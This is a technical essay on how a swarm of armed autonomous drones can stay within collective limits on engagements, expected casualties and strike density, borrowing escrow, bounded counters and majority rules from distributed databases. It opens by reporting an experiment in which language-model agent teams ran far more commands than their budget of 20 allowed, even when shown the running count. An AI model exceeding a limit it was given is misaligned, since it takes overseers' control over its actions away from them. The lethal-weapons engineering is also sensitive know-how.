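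| Version | Trials over the limit | Commands the team ran |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that saw the running count | 4 of 5 | median of 29 |
| Ledger that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas, 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

Refusing the extra commands didn't make the teams do worse. Their average score for partial progress was 0.874, against 0.860 for ordinary teams. The teams with fixed quotas scored 0.960, but they ran with another check switched off, so their score is only roughly comparable.

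Each version had only five trials. The difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 is still unlikely to be luck (about 1 chance in 250), but 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 is weaker evidence (about 1 in 40). Both comparisons come from one task and one model, and the agents were software agents working on files, not drones.

That last difference matters most for the teams that saw the count. The mathematics doesn't explain why they exceeded the limit, because an agent with access to the count could have stopped at 20. A language model given a limit may still exceed it, whereas designers can write a drone's firing rule as fixed code that always enforces a limit of 12. We can therefore infer little from this result about a drone with such a rule and an up-to-date count.

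Even if every drone can see the count, two drones could both read a total of 11 and fire at the same moment, bringing the total to 13. To prevent this, either something has to approve engagements one at a time, or planners have to divide the permission among the drones beforehand.

In an earlier round of the experiment, the software meant to enforce the limit made no difference over 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal record while the teams ran between 22 and 67 commands. The same error could occur in a swarm if its software counted engagements but the order limited munitions.

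A separate test by Heng suggests that even a cleverer drone would not be able to work out the total for itself. A language model read a log of changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. When the final event was missing from the log, there were three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 of 40 tasks right. The model got between 12 and 17 right, whether it reasoned for longer, worked in two roles or took a vote over five attempts. It got all 40 right when one added sentence gave the missing fact.

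A drone has one advantage over that model. The model needed a different answer in each case, but holding fire keeps the swarm within its cap whatever the total is. A drone that lacks the count can therefore always obey the cap if its designers make holding fire the default, though it can't use the whole cap.

### Why spacing is easier

Strictly speaking, a spacing limit can't be split into separate rules for each drone any more than a limit on a count can, even though groups of robots can keep their distance from each other without a central controller. Suppose two drones must stay 30 metres apart, and there are two hovering points, A and B. The first drone may be at A while the second is at B, or the other way round. Combining the first drone's position from one arrangement with the second drone's position from the other puts both at the same point. *Optimal Distributed Multi-Robot Communication-Aware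 Trajectory Planning using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2024) also treats minimum clearance between robots as a constraint that does not separate.

Spacing works in practice because each drone can see what it needs to know. Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, study group goals that can be written as a sum over pairs of neighbours. Write *x*ᵢ for the position of robot *i*. The group tries to reduce

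*J* = sum of *J*ᵢⱼ(distance between *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ), over all pairs of neighbours *i* and *j*.

Each term penalizes one pair of robots for being the wrong distance apart. When robot *i* moves, only the terms containing *x*ᵢ change, and those involve only its neighbours. The robot can therefore choose its next move from its neighbours' relative positions, which it measures with a range sensor. Notomista and Egerstedt use this method to make robots form shapes and spread out over an area, and they tested it on a team of ground robots.

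A cap on engagements lacks this structure, because a strike five kilometres away uses up as much of the cap as one in the next street. The cap is also harder to enforce because the strikes that count toward it may be over before a drone arrives, and a strike beyond the cap can't be undone. Two drones that drift too close, by contrast, can detect this and move apart.

The density limit falls in between, because only engagements in the same cell matter. *Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2025) deals with the density of the robots themselves. Enforcing its density constraint directly would require every robot to have real-time information about all the others. The paper's alternative requires information only about nearby robots, and it keeps the swarm safe if each robot allows for the most dangerous behaviour by its neighbours.

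The same caution would work for engagements. Before firing, a drone could assume that every other drone able to fire into the cell has already done so. If the limit is four engagements and only four drones can fire into the cell, each assumes three earlier engagements and may make the fourth. If ten can, each must assume nine and hold fire, so the cell gets none of the four engagements the limit allows.

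A drone could also watch for explosions, but it would miss any that were behind buildings or happened before it arrived, such as a strike at 10:05 that it needs to account for at 10:50.

Drones that can communicate with their neighbours don't each need a link to every other drone. *Distributed Resource Allocation for Human-Autonomy Teaming under Coupled Constraints* (2025) turns a constraint on a whole team into one for each member, using extra variables that neighbours exchange. For a swarm, such a variable could record permission to fire that one drone has passed to another. The transfer lowers one drone's limit and raises the other's by the same amount, so the total stays the same.

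*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) also splits a team-wide constraint into local ones. If every robot keeps to its own constraint, the team satisfies the overall constraint as calculated from the robots' estimates, which may differ from the true values. If radios are jammed, all the drones in a group could have the same estimate of 9 for the total when it is already 12.

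### The mission's limits, sorted

Any ceiling can be split into rules for each drone if planners accept a less effective mission, since drones that never fire stay within every ceiling. Saying that a limit "needs shared information" is therefore a judgement that splitting it would hamper the mission too much. The table also includes the linked substations and the pause after a grave incident, which were also mentioned as things an order should cover.

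| Limit | Class | Reason, or what a split gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike zone | Exactly splittable | Each drone checks its target against a stored map |
| Ceiling of 0.5 expected casualties per engagement | Exactly splittable, if other strikes don't change the harm | Each drone checks only its own strike |
| 12 engagements in total | Splittable by giving up permitted actions | Some drones may never fire, even if the others don't |
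| Harm budget of 3 | Splittable by giving up permitted actions | One drone can't use a share that another leaves unused |
| 4 engagements per cell in 60 minutes | Splittable by giving up permitted actions | Only four drones may fire into each cell, so it closes for good after four engagements |
| Harm that compounds, such as losing several substations | Needs shared information | The harm from a strike depends on which targets others have hit |
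| Pause after a confirmed grave incident | Needs shared information | A drone can't see an incident that another drone caused |

Splitting one limit into rules for each drone doesn't enforce the others. Assigning four drones to each of four cells satisfies the density limit but allows 16 drones to fire, which exceeds the cap of 12. Planners would have to arm at most 12 of them and divide the harm budget into shares separately.

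Compounding harm is a difficult case. In the earlier example, no clinic lost power until a second substation was destroyed. If the commander's limit is that no clinic may lose power, any drone may destroy a substation provided no other drone destroys one. The two-drone proof applies again, but this time a running total doesn't help. Each drone's separate estimate is zero, so a ledger that only added up those estimates would approve all three strikes.

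This also weakens the ceiling of 0.5, which otherwise seems to work as a per-drone rule, because another drone's strike can make the estimate wrong. Where planners know that targets are linked, the safest split is to let only one drone attack any of them, or to put only one of them on the list. Where planners don't know, shared information may not help either, because a drone that receives information about the first substation still needs a map of which clinics depend on it.

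How much the drones have to share differs from limit to limit. According to Heng, a record is enough to judge every request correctly only if it distinguishes between any two situations in which different actions are allowed. For the 20-command budget, a record of only whether any commands were left would be the same with ten left as with one, so it wouldn't show whether to allow a request for five.

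By that standard, the cap of 12 needs one number, the count of engagements so far. The harm budget also needs one, the exact amount remaining, because 0.3 is enough for a strike estimated at 0.2 but not for one at 0.5. The density limit needs 16 timestamps, for the last four engagements in each of the four cells. The limit on compounding harm needs a list of the linked targets already destroyed, and the pause needs a yes or no. All of this would fit in a short radio message, so the amount of data is a much smaller problem than getting it to each drone before it fires.

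## Dividing the limit before launch

A drone that has lost contact can still keep to a collective limit if planners give it a fixed share of that limit, its *allowance*, before takeoff. The drone may use its allowance without further approval, and once the allowance is gone it holds fire for the rest of the mission. For the cap of 12, planners can give 12 of the 40 drones a permit for one engagement each and give the other 28 none. The swarm then cannot exceed 12 engagements, even if the radio fails.

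### Why the total holds

Write *L* for the limit and *a*ᵢ for the allowance of drone *i*. Planners choose the allowances so that

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₄₀ ≤ *L*.

Before each engagement, the drone adds the size of that engagement to what it has already used, and fires only if the result is no more than *a*ᵢ. The size is 1 for a cap on engagements, and the estimated harm for a harm budget. If *u*ᵢ(*t*) is what drone *i* has used by time *t*, this rule keeps *u*ᵢ(*t*) at or below *a*ᵢ at every moment. Adding up all 40 drones gives

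*u*₁(*t*) + *u*₂(*t*) + … + *u*₄₀(*t*) ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₄₀ ≤ *L*.

No step in this proof involves a message, so the result holds with perfect radio, with no radio, or with the swarm broken into any number of groups. Take the earlier swarm that split into two groups after three engagements and could reach a total of 21. With permits, only nine engagements remain after the first three. If drones in one group hold five of them and drones in the other hold four, the most the swarm can do is

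3 + 5 + 4 = 12.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove a general result for teams of AI agents that share a budget: a group that loses contact with the rest can spend only what its own members held at that moment.

The drone must deduct the engagement from its allowance before it releases the munition. If it deducted afterwards and its computer restarted in between, it would still hold a permit it had already used. Zhu and Wang require the same order in software, where an agent must save its reservation to permanent storage before it sends a request. A badly timed restart can still make the drone lose a permit it never used, but that error only lowers the total. Similarly, *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) notes that software that loses track of part of its budget can only use less than it was allowed.

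Planners can enforce the cap on engagements physically by loading munitions on twelve drones and sending the other 28 unarmed, so the cap holds even if the software fails. A harm budget cannot be enforced this way, and the proof limits only the sum of the drones' own estimates of harm, which may be too low.

### Escrow in databases

Database engineers call this method *escrow*, after the practice of setting money aside for a particular purpose. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) mainly covers a single database in which many users draw on one number, such as the stock of a product. Ordinary systems locked the number until the user drawing on it had finished. O'Neil's system sets aside only the quantity a user requests, and guarantees that the user can take it at any later time and in any order relative to the others.

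O'Neil gives the example of a company making a deal on several continents over unreliable communication lines. At the start, an escrow officer moves the necessary money into a separate account. If a line fails, or a hurricane or revolution cuts off one of the sites, the company can still use the rest of its money, and only the money set aside is in doubt.

In *The Demarcation Protocol*, Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994) worked out how to divide a limit between separate sites, an idea they trace to informal suggestions from 1980 onwards. In their example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base keeps at least 50, the total can't fall below 100, so each can send away 30 aircraft without consulting the other. This is equivalent to capping total departures at 60 and allowing each base 30. The bases could also choose minimums of 30 and 70,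 which would allow 50 departures from one and 10 from the other. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina prove that the limit holds in either case, without assuming that any message ever arrives.

More recently, *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to copies of a database in distant data centres. In its example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 "rights" to subtract, and each of three copies can receive ten. The paper explains that a copy needs only its own records because no other copy can use its rights, so those records include every right it has used. Mazumdar and Chrysanthis use escrow and the demarcation protocol for mobile computers that keep working while cut off from their server, a situation closer to a drone's.

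### What an equal split costs

Dividing the harm budget equally among all 40 drones sounds fair, but gives each one only

3 ÷ 40 = 0.075.

A strike with an expected harm of 0.1 exceeds this allowance, so no drone may make it, even at the start of the mission when no drone has used any of the budget. With a shared count, the swarm could make twelve such strikes and use only 1.2 of its budget of 3. A drone can't make three quarters of a strike, so a small allowance may be useless.

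The equal split is worse still when planners also issue twelve permits to fire, because the 28 drones without a permit hold 28 × 0.075 = 2.1 of the harm budget and can never use it. Planners should attach the harm allowance to the permits instead. Twelve permits of 0.25 each use the cap and the budget exactly, and a strike with an expected harm of 0.1 is allowed again.

That leaves the cost of the permits themselves. Suppose ten drones, chosen by chance, meet a valid target. A shared count would let all ten fire. With permits, the average number that can fire is

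10 × 12 ÷ 40 = 3.

The other seven have to leave alone a target that the collective limit would have allowed them to attack. There is also about a 1.5 per cent chance that none of the ten has a permit.

An allowance also acts as a ceiling on each strike. A drone with 0.25 can't make a strike with an expected harm of 0.4, although the mission's per-drone ceiling is 0.5. This may be an advantage. Suppose half of all valid targets have an expected harm of 0.1 and half have 0.4. Planners could issue twelve permits of 0.25, which are good only for the safer targets, or seven permits of 0.4, which are good for both and use 2.8 of the budget. If ten drones meet a target, the averages are

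12 × ¼ × ½ = 1.5 engagements, with an expected harm of 0.15, and

7 × ¼ = 1.75 engagements, with an expected harm of about 0.44.

The smaller allowances give up a quarter of an engagement on average and cut expected harm by about two thirds.

### Choosing better shares

**Unequal shares.** Planners who have some idea where the targets are can give the permits to the drones most likely to meet one. Suppose 15 drones each have a 50 per cent chance of meeting a target and the other 25 have a 10 per cent chance, so that ten drones still meet one on average. If all twelve permits go to drones among the 15, the average number of engagements rises from 3 to 12 × 0.5 = 6. If the forecast is wrong and the permit holders have only the 10 per cent chance, the average falls to 1.2, but the swarm still can't exceed its limit.

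Harm allowances can be unequal, like the command quotas in Heng's experiment. For example, three permits of 0.5, three of 0.25 and six of 0.125 also add up to 3.

**Permits for one cell.** Twelve permits that are valid anywhere don't enforce the density limit, because all twelve holders might fire into the same cell within an hour. The simplest remedy is to tie three permits to each of the four cells. The total is still twelve, no cell can have more than three engagements however they are timed, and with 0.25 attached to each permit the harm budget holds too. This list enforces all three limits of the invented mission without a clock or a radio. The drawback is that the swarm must ignore a fourth target in any cell, even if the other three cells turn out to be empty.

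**Permits for a cell and an hour.** When planners expect most of the targets in one cell over a long day, they can issue permits that are valid only in that cell and only during a stated hour. Four permits per clock hour would allow eight engagements within minutes around the turn of the hour, but two per clock hour are safe. Any 60-minute period overlaps at most two clock hours, so it contains at most

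2 + 2 = 4 engagements.

At this rate the swarm could use all twelve permits in a single cell over six hours. Planners could instead issue four permits every second hour, which allows a larger burst but closes the cell during the hours between. Both schedules rely on the drones' clocks. If two clocks can differ by up to two minutes, each permit should end two minutes before the hour. Otherwise a late engagement from the 10 o'clock batch and an early one from the 12 o'clock batch could fall within the same 60 minutes as the two from the 11 o'clock batch.

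Giving permits an expiry time is useful when the estimates behind them go out of date. For instance, permits based on night-time population figures can lapse at dawn. Letting a permit lapse is always safe, because it only reduces what the swarm may do. Replacing it can break the limit, because an action taken under the old permit may still take effect. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, one for each of two AI agents. The first agent sends its payment, but the reply is lost. After a while the controller assumes the payment failed and gives that share to the second agent, which spends it along with its own. The first payment then goes through, so the team has made three payments on a budget of two.

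A commander who has heard nothing from four permit holders can't know whether they fired. The permits lapsed at 11:00, but the drones may have fired at 10:40. If the commander issues four replacements, the total can reach 16, which is over the limit of 12. The commander therefore has to count the four unreported permits as used. The density limit allows more flexibility because an engagement stops counting toward it after 60 minutes. Planners can load the next hour's permits for a cell without knowing whether the last ones were used, as long as the permits for the whole mission add up to no more than 12.

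The commander can load eight permits and keep four in reserve to send to drones that report a target and have no permit. The reserve counts as one more share of the limit, so the total remains 8 + 4 = 12. If ten of the 40 drones meet a target, a permit loaded at random has a 25 per cent chance of being on one of them. A reserved permit is used whenever the link works and a drone without a permit has found a target. If the link works either for every drone or for none, the reserve is therefore the better choice when the link's chance of working is above 25 per cent. With a perfect link, the reserve raises the average from 3 engagements to about 6. If the link fails, the average falls to 2 because the four reserved permits go unused.

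A commander who sends a permit and gets no reply must treat it as delivered and not send it to another drone. Drones that can still reach each other might also transfer allowances they don't need.

The harm budget holds in every row of this table as long as the harm allowances add up to no more than 3.

| Arrangement | Cap of 12 | 4 per cell in 60 minutes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 of harm for each of 40 drones | No, all 40 may fire | No | Every strike above 0.075 |
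| 12 permits, valid anywhere | Yes | No | Targets met by the other 28 drones |
| 12 permits, three tied to each cell | Yes | Yes | A fourth target in any cell |
| 12 permits tied to a cell and a clock hour, two at most for each pair | Yes | Yes | Permits whose hour passes without a target |
| 12 permits that expire, valid anywhere | Yes, if nobody replaces silent ones | No | Targets met after the expiry time |
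| 8 permits loaded and 4 in reserve | Yes | Only if each is tied to a cell as above | The reserve, if the link fails |

### Letting each drone decide by chance

A list of permit holders takes some planning, and a tempting shortcut avoids it. Every drone runs the same code, and when it meets a valid target it draws a random number and fires with probability 0.3. If all 40 drones meet a target, the average number of engagements is

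40 × 0.3 = 12.

But the actual number varies from mission to mission, as the number of heads does in 40 tosses of a coin. For a firing probability *p*, the chance of more than 12 engagements is the sum of

C(40, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 13 to 40,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones out of 40. At *p* = 0.3 this comes to about 42 per cent. In roughly one mission in nine, the swarm makes 16 engagements or more.

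Lowering the probability helps, but the average falls with it.

| Rule | Average if all 40 meet a target | Chance of exceeding 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire with probability 0.3 | 12 | 42% |
| Fire with probability 0.2 | 8 | 4.3% |
| Fire with probability 0.165 | 6.6 | Just under 1% |
| Twelve permits | 12 | 0 |

To bring the risk below 1 per cent, planners have to accept little more than half the engagements that permits would allow. The random rule compares no better with permits when targets are scarce. If only ten drones meet a target, a probability of 0.165 gives an average of 1.65 engagements, against 3 with permits. A 1 per cent risk per mission also gives about an 18 per cent chance of at least one breach over twenty missions in which every drone meets a target.

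Those figures also assume that each drone draws only once. If a drone draws again at every new target and meets five of them, its chance of firing at some point rises from 16.5 to about 59 per cent, and the whole swarm averages nearly 24 engagements. A programming mistake could do more damage. If all 40 drones start their random number generators from the same value, they will all draw the same number, and the entire swarm will have a 16.5 per cent chance of firing.

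Better code would fix those faults but not the basic problem. Zhu and Wang consider two groups that are out of contact with each other when one unit of the budget remains. If each group has some chance of using it, there is some chance that both will.

Planners who want to use chance can do so safely by drawing lots before launch to decide which twelve drones get permits. Each drone then has the same 0.3 chance of being able to fire, but no more than twelve drones can fire in total.

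### The objection that fixed shares waste capacity

Zhu and Wang themselves say that dividing a budget in advance leaves capacity with members that turn out not to need it. They are right, and the loss can be calculated for the invented mission. If *k* drones meet a valid target, a perfect shared count allows *k* engagements, up to 12, while permits assigned at random allow an average of 0.3 × *k*. The table assumes that every strike fits within its harm allowance and that the density limit doesn't block any strikes.

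| Drones that meet a valid target | Engagements with a perfect shared count | Average with twelve random permits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 40 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The loss is greatest when exactly 12 drones meet a target, and it disappears when all 40 do. The middle rows matter most for a search mission, where losing 6 to 8 of 10 or 12 engagements is a serious military setback. For linked strikes, the loss also reduces the military advantage that the commander may count on before launch.

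But a perfect shared count is only available while the links work. When they fail, no method can both let every drone use whatever is left of the cap and guarantee that the swarm stops at 12. The guarantee leads to the loss shown in the table, which the commander can compare with the value of the targets before launch.

Planners who want to avoid this drawback could overbook permits, as airlines overbook seats, but the allowances would then add up to more than the limit and the proof would no longer apply. For example, if they expected 20 drones to meet a target, they might issue 24 permits because, on average, only 12 of those 20 drones would hold one. The number of permit holders that meet a target varies by chance, however, and the swarm would exceed its limit of 12 in about 37 per cent of such missions. If more drones than expected met a target, the total could reach 24.

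Cautious estimates are a second source of waste, which better information can reduce. Khan measured this in software that reserves money before an AI agent calls a language model. A simple fixed estimate reserved four to six times what the calls cost. A more exact method came close to the real cost, but delayed each call by about one to two seconds. Software can also take back the unused part of a reservation when the bill arrives. A drone can't correct its deductions this way because it can't measure the harm it has caused.

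Planners should therefore apply a safety margin in only one place. If they load a budget of 1 instead of 3 and also triple each harm estimate, but the original estimates were right, the swarm stops at a true expected harm of about 0.33.

The waste is smallest when planners know the targets in advance. Suppose a mission targets twelve identified radars, three in each cell. Planners can assign one drone to each radar and give it a permit for that cell. A permit then goes unused only if the drone doesn't arrive, the radar has moved, or the strike would now cause more harm than the allowance covers.

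## Keeping a shared count during the mission

Fixed allowances keep the swarm within its limits without communication, but they leave many permits with drones that never meet a target. Drones that can communicate some of the time could instead share a running count and use the whole cap. But even a count that is only seconds out of date can let the swarm exceed its limit.

### Six drones and one remaining place

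Suppose the swarm has made 11 of its 12 engagements. Six drones each have a valid target and know about all 11. Each calculates that one more makes 12, which the cap allows, and fires. The total is

11 + 6 = 17.

Unlike the AI agents that exceeded their limit even though they could see the count, these drones follow their rule exactly. Each drone had the correct count when it checked.

Balegas and colleagues measured the same fault in a database. They set a counter to 6,000 and let several users subtract from it. Each user's software read the counter, checked that it was above zero and then subtracted. The users subtracted more than 6,000 in total. The excess grew with the number of users, because more of them could act between one user's check and subtraction.

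To find the worst case in general, consider the last engagement. The drone that made it knew of at most *L* − 1 earlier ones, where *L* is the limit. Write *u* for the number of earlier engagements it had not heard about. Then

total ≤ (*L* − 1) + *u* + 1 = *L* + *u*.

If *m* drones can each fire once before they receive reports of the others' shots, *u* is at most *m* − 1. With six drones and a limit *L* of 12, the total can reach 12 + 5 = 17. If each can fire *g* times before any reports arrive, the total can reach *L* + (*m* − 1) × *g*. For example, six drones that start from a count of 10 and fire twice each would bring the total to 22.

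The swarm can exceed its harm budget in the same way. If it has used 2.5 of a budget of 3 and six drones each make a strike with an expected harm of 0.5, the total rises to 5.5.

Planners can allow for late reports by lowering the count at which drones stop. If at most five engagements can be unreported at any time, drones that stop at a known count of 7 keep the true total at or below 12, but the swarm may stop at 7 even when every report has arrived.

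*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) describes a less wasteful approach for airline bookings. The booking system can rely on somewhat old data while most seats are empty, but needs more accurate data as the plane fills. A swarm could likewise make its first seven engagements on an old count, then wait for all outstanding reports before each of the last five. Neither approach works if the links may fail for the rest of the mission, because any of the other 39 drones might then have fired without reporting it, and a cap of 12 is too small to leave a margin for that.

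### Reserving a place before firing

A ledger prevents the overshoot by counting each engagement before it happens and handling one request at a time. It can run at headquarters, on a larger aircraft or on one of the drones. The procedure has four steps:

1. The drone sends a request with a unique number, the target's cell and the expected harm.
2. The ledger adds the request to all earlier engagements and reservations. If every total stays within its limit, it saves the reservation and sends an approval. Otherwise it refuses.
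3. The drone fires only after it has received the approval.
4. The drone reports what it did. If it fired, the ledger marks the place as used. If it didn't fire and can no longer do so under that approval, the ledger releases the place.

When the six drones send their requests, the ledger gives the twelfth place to whichever request it handles first and refuses the other five. If the approval doesn't reach the drone, the drone repeats its request with the same request number, and the ledger resends the approval instead of reserving another place.

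A drone that goes silent after receiving an approval has to be treated like a silent permit holder, because it may have fired. Zhu and Wang require its place to be counted as used until there is reliable evidence of what happened. If that evidence never arrives, the place cannot be used again.

They also require evidence before treating an action as not taken: the component that carries out the action must have a record that it never accepted the request, and must reject it from then on. On a drone, this component would be the controller that releases the munition. It must delete the approval before the drone reports that it held fire. Otherwise the ledger could give the place to a second drone while the first could still use it.

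Every place is then in exactly one state:

unused + reserved + unresolved + used + written off = 12.

Suppose the commander allowed 12 engagements. The swarm has used seven places, silent drones hold three, and two are unused, so the swarm can make two more engagements. If the silent drones never fired, it will stop at 9 engagements instead of 12. Zhu and Wang accept this loss and record written-off places separately so that it stays visible. They tested their method by making programs crash at awkward moments, and the swarm stayed within its budget in every case they tried. Their checks also caught a deliberately faulty version that gave places back after a timeout.

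Silence from a drone has less effect on the density limit than on the cap of 12. If each approval expires after five minutes, the ledger can reuse the place in that cell 65 minutes after the approval, but the approval still counts towards the cap.

A ledger lets any drone that can contact it use any engagement left under the limit, but each engagement requires a message to the ledger and a reply. A drone that can't contact the ledger must hold fire, and if the enemy shoots down the drone that runs the ledger, the whole swarm must hold fire.

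### One count-keeper for each cell

One drone in each cell could act as the *count-keeper* and run a small ledger for that cell. It can enforce the density limit exactly, because every engagement in the cell needs its approval. Drones in the same cell are close together, so they are more likely to have a working link to it. Gilbert and Lynch suggest a similar use of geography for a website such as Craigslist, which could keep Californian data on the west coast and New York data on the east coast, so that most users depend only on servers near them.

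Four keepers that each allowed four engagements would together allow 16. Planners therefore have to divide the cap as well, for example by giving each keeper three places and 0.75 of the harm budget. Suppose ten drones meet a valid target: six in one cell, two in another and one in each of the other two. If the harm allowances are large enough, the keepers approve

3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 engagements.

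If the keepers can reach each other, one can give a spare place to the busiest cell, which then reaches its density limit of four. The total rises to eight. Twelve permits given to drones at random would have allowed an average of three.

Replacing a lost keeper is risky because the old one may still be working but out of contact. Each keeper can then approve three engagements from the same share. Balegas and colleagues faced a similar problem when machines joined or failed, because two could briefly process changes to the same counter. Their database accepted the first change and rejected the other, but a divided swarm has no common database to do this.

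One solution is to give each keeper's authority an end time. The new keeper waits until the old authority and every approval issued under it have expired, then another 60 minutes so that earlier engagements no longer count towards the density limit. Even then, it can't reuse the old keeper's share of the cap unless it has a complete record of what that keeper approved.

### Passing on unused permits

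Drones can also share capacity without a ledger by passing permits directly to each other. Balegas and colleagues developed a *bounded counter* that does this for copies of a database. A drone using their method would calculate its permits as

held = issued at launch + received − given away − used.

As with a fixed allowance, a drone always has a complete record of the permits it has used or given away. It may not yet have received notice of a permit that another drone has sent it, so its count of the permits it has left can be too low but never too high. A missing message therefore can't lead it to fire without a permit.

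Only the drone holding a permit may transfer it. If headquarters could reassign a permit remotely, the holder might use it before the message arrived, and two drones could fire on the same permit.

Suppose drone 1 has a permit but no target, while drone 2 has a target but no permit. When drone 2 asks for the permit, drone 1 records the transfer and then sends that record to drone 2. If the message doesn't arrive, neither drone can use the permit until drone 1 sends the record again or another drone relays it. If the message arrives twice, drone 2 still gains only one permit, because the record contains a running total of transfers, which a repeated message doesn't change. Balegas and colleagues checked their design with a formal verification tool, which found no case that broke the limit.

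In the tests, copies of the database that were running low on rights requested more in the background, before they needed them. Most operations were fast, but a copy that had run out had to wait for a transfer, and these delays became more frequent as the total approached its limit. A swarm with twelve permits for forty drones is short of permits from the start, so a transfer would often have to happen after a drone has found a target.

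Drones can transfer harm allowances too. If two drones each have an allowance of 0.25 and the first gives the second 0.15, the second can make a strike with an expected harm of 0.4, and the first has 0.1 left.

Some budgets also refill. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses a bounded counter for a health system's budget, which grows when payments arrive and shrinks when the system buys supplies. The cap of 12 never refills, but room under the density limit does. Planners could issue four permits for a cell, each of which becomes valid again 60 minutes after a drone uses it. The cell could then have at most four engagements in any 60 minutes. A drone with one munition can't use its permit again, so it would pass the permit to another drone, along with the time it becomes valid. The drones would still need separate permits for the cap of 12.

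An unarmed drone can't use a permit, so allowing transfers means arming more than twelve drones. Planners then lose the physical safeguard of arming only twelve, and the cap depends on software.

### When the swarm splits

All these methods have the same problem when a partition splits the swarm into groups that can't reach each other. Under the *CAP theorem*, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, no service can guarantee both that its answers are correct and that every request gets an answer if messages can fail to arrive. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch later proved a formal version. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that researchers already knew about this trade-off in the 1970s.

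As with databases that have lost contact, a group of drones that last heard a count of 11 can't tell whether another group has since made the twelfth engagement. Waiting longer doesn't help unless the link returns. Gilbert and Lynch add that a slow message can cause the same problem even without a partition.

A group of drones cut off from the shared count has to stop, use only the permits it already holds, or continue from its last count and risk exceeding the limit.

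Under a *majority rule*, a group may approve engagements only if it contains more than half of the original swarm, which is at least 21 of the 40 drones. Two groups can't both meet this condition, because that would take 42 drones. If the swarm splits into groups of 25 and 15 after three engagements, the 25 drones may continue and the 15 must hold fire.

The larger group also needs the correct count. The swarm can ensure this by saving every approval on at least 21 drones before any drone acts on it. At most 15 of those drones can be in the smaller group, so at least six are in the larger one. The larger group then has a record of all three engagements and can carry out up to nine more.

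Transferable permits divide the remaining capacity differently. Suppose that when the link breaks, nine drones have a valid target, the larger group holds five unused permits, and the smaller group holds four.

| Drones with a valid target | Final total, majority rule | Final total, transferable permits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in the larger group | 12 | 8 |
| 6 in the larger group, 3 in the smaller | 9 | 11 |
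| 9 in the smaller group | 3 | 7 |

The majority rule does better when the targets are near the larger group, but planners can't know beforehand which group will be larger. The rule can also force the whole swarm to hold fire, as it would if the 25 drones split again into 14 and 11, because no group would then have the required 21.

Losses cause the same problem. The survivors can't distinguish a destroyed drone from one that is out of contact, so they still need 21 drones to approve an engagement. If the drones destroy themselves when they attack, only 29 remain after eleven engagements, and 21 of those must be in contact to approve the twelfth.

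Planners can reduce the number of drones needed to approve each engagement by keeping copies of the ledger on five drones and requiring approval from three of them. Google's Chubby, a service that coordinates other programs, also keeps copies on several servers and can carry on when a minority of them fail. Gilbert and Lynch point out that this works well for Chubby because its servers usually sit in one data centre, where communication is fast and reliable. It would work less well for drones under jamming, which lack such communication.

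Planners could combine the two methods by issuing eight transferable permits and keeping four places under the majority rule. Each group could use the permits it holds, but only a group with a majority could use the four shared places. The total would still be at most 12.

If every group instead continues from the last shared count, the possible excess depends on how much of the cap was left. In the earlier example, two groups that split after three engagements could reach a total of 21, and three groups could reach 30. If the split comes after eleven engagements, two groups can reach only 13. A commander who finds 13 acceptable should openly set the limit at 13 rather than allow the extra engagement only when radio contact fails.

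Holding fire need not end the mission. Gilbert and Lynch describe databases that let users read old data, but not change it, while the network is split. Drones that have lost contact can similarly keep observing, relay messages or fly home.

### Approximate counts and prices

Other methods keep an approximate total without strict approvals. In *gossip*, drones exchange information with whichever neighbours are in range, so it gradually spreads through the swarm. To estimate a total, each drone can start with the number 1 if it has fired and 0 if it hasn't. When two drones communicate, both replace their numbers with the average of the two. After enough exchanges, every drone's number is close to the average for the swarm. If 11 of 40 drones have fired, that average is 11 ÷ 40 = 0.275, and multiplying it by 40 gives the total.

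Until the averaging has finished, a drone whose neighbours haven't fired may still estimate a total of zero. To tell a total of 11 from 12, a drone needs an average accurate to within about 0.0125. If a drone crashes after firing but before it shares its number, the estimate never includes that engagement. The count therefore becomes correct only if drones stop firing for long enough and all the reports get through.

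Drones can instead exchange lists of numbered engagements, which prevents double counting. A list can still be incomplete, so a drone may underestimate what the swarm has already done. This makes missing information unsafe, unlike in a system of permits, where it leads a drone to underestimate what it may do.

In a simulation in *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms* (Guitouni and Becker, 2026), robots monitored points that each needed at least one, two or three robots. Each robot counted only itself and the robots within communication range, so it sometimes covered a point that distant robots were already covering. This wasted energy, and the total cost averaged 46 or 69 per cent above the lowest possible, depending on the set-up. Every point still had enough robots because the requirement was a minimum, but the same undercounting would break a maximum limit.

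Guitouni and Becker also prevent neighbouring robots from all withdrawing from a point at once. Before a robot withdraws, it subtracts every neighbour that plans to do the same. In the opening example, each of the six drones would count the other five planned engagements as well as its own, reach a total of 17 and hold fire. They would keep to the cap but leave the last place unused unless they had a rule for choosing which drone should fire. Drones outside communication range could still fire.

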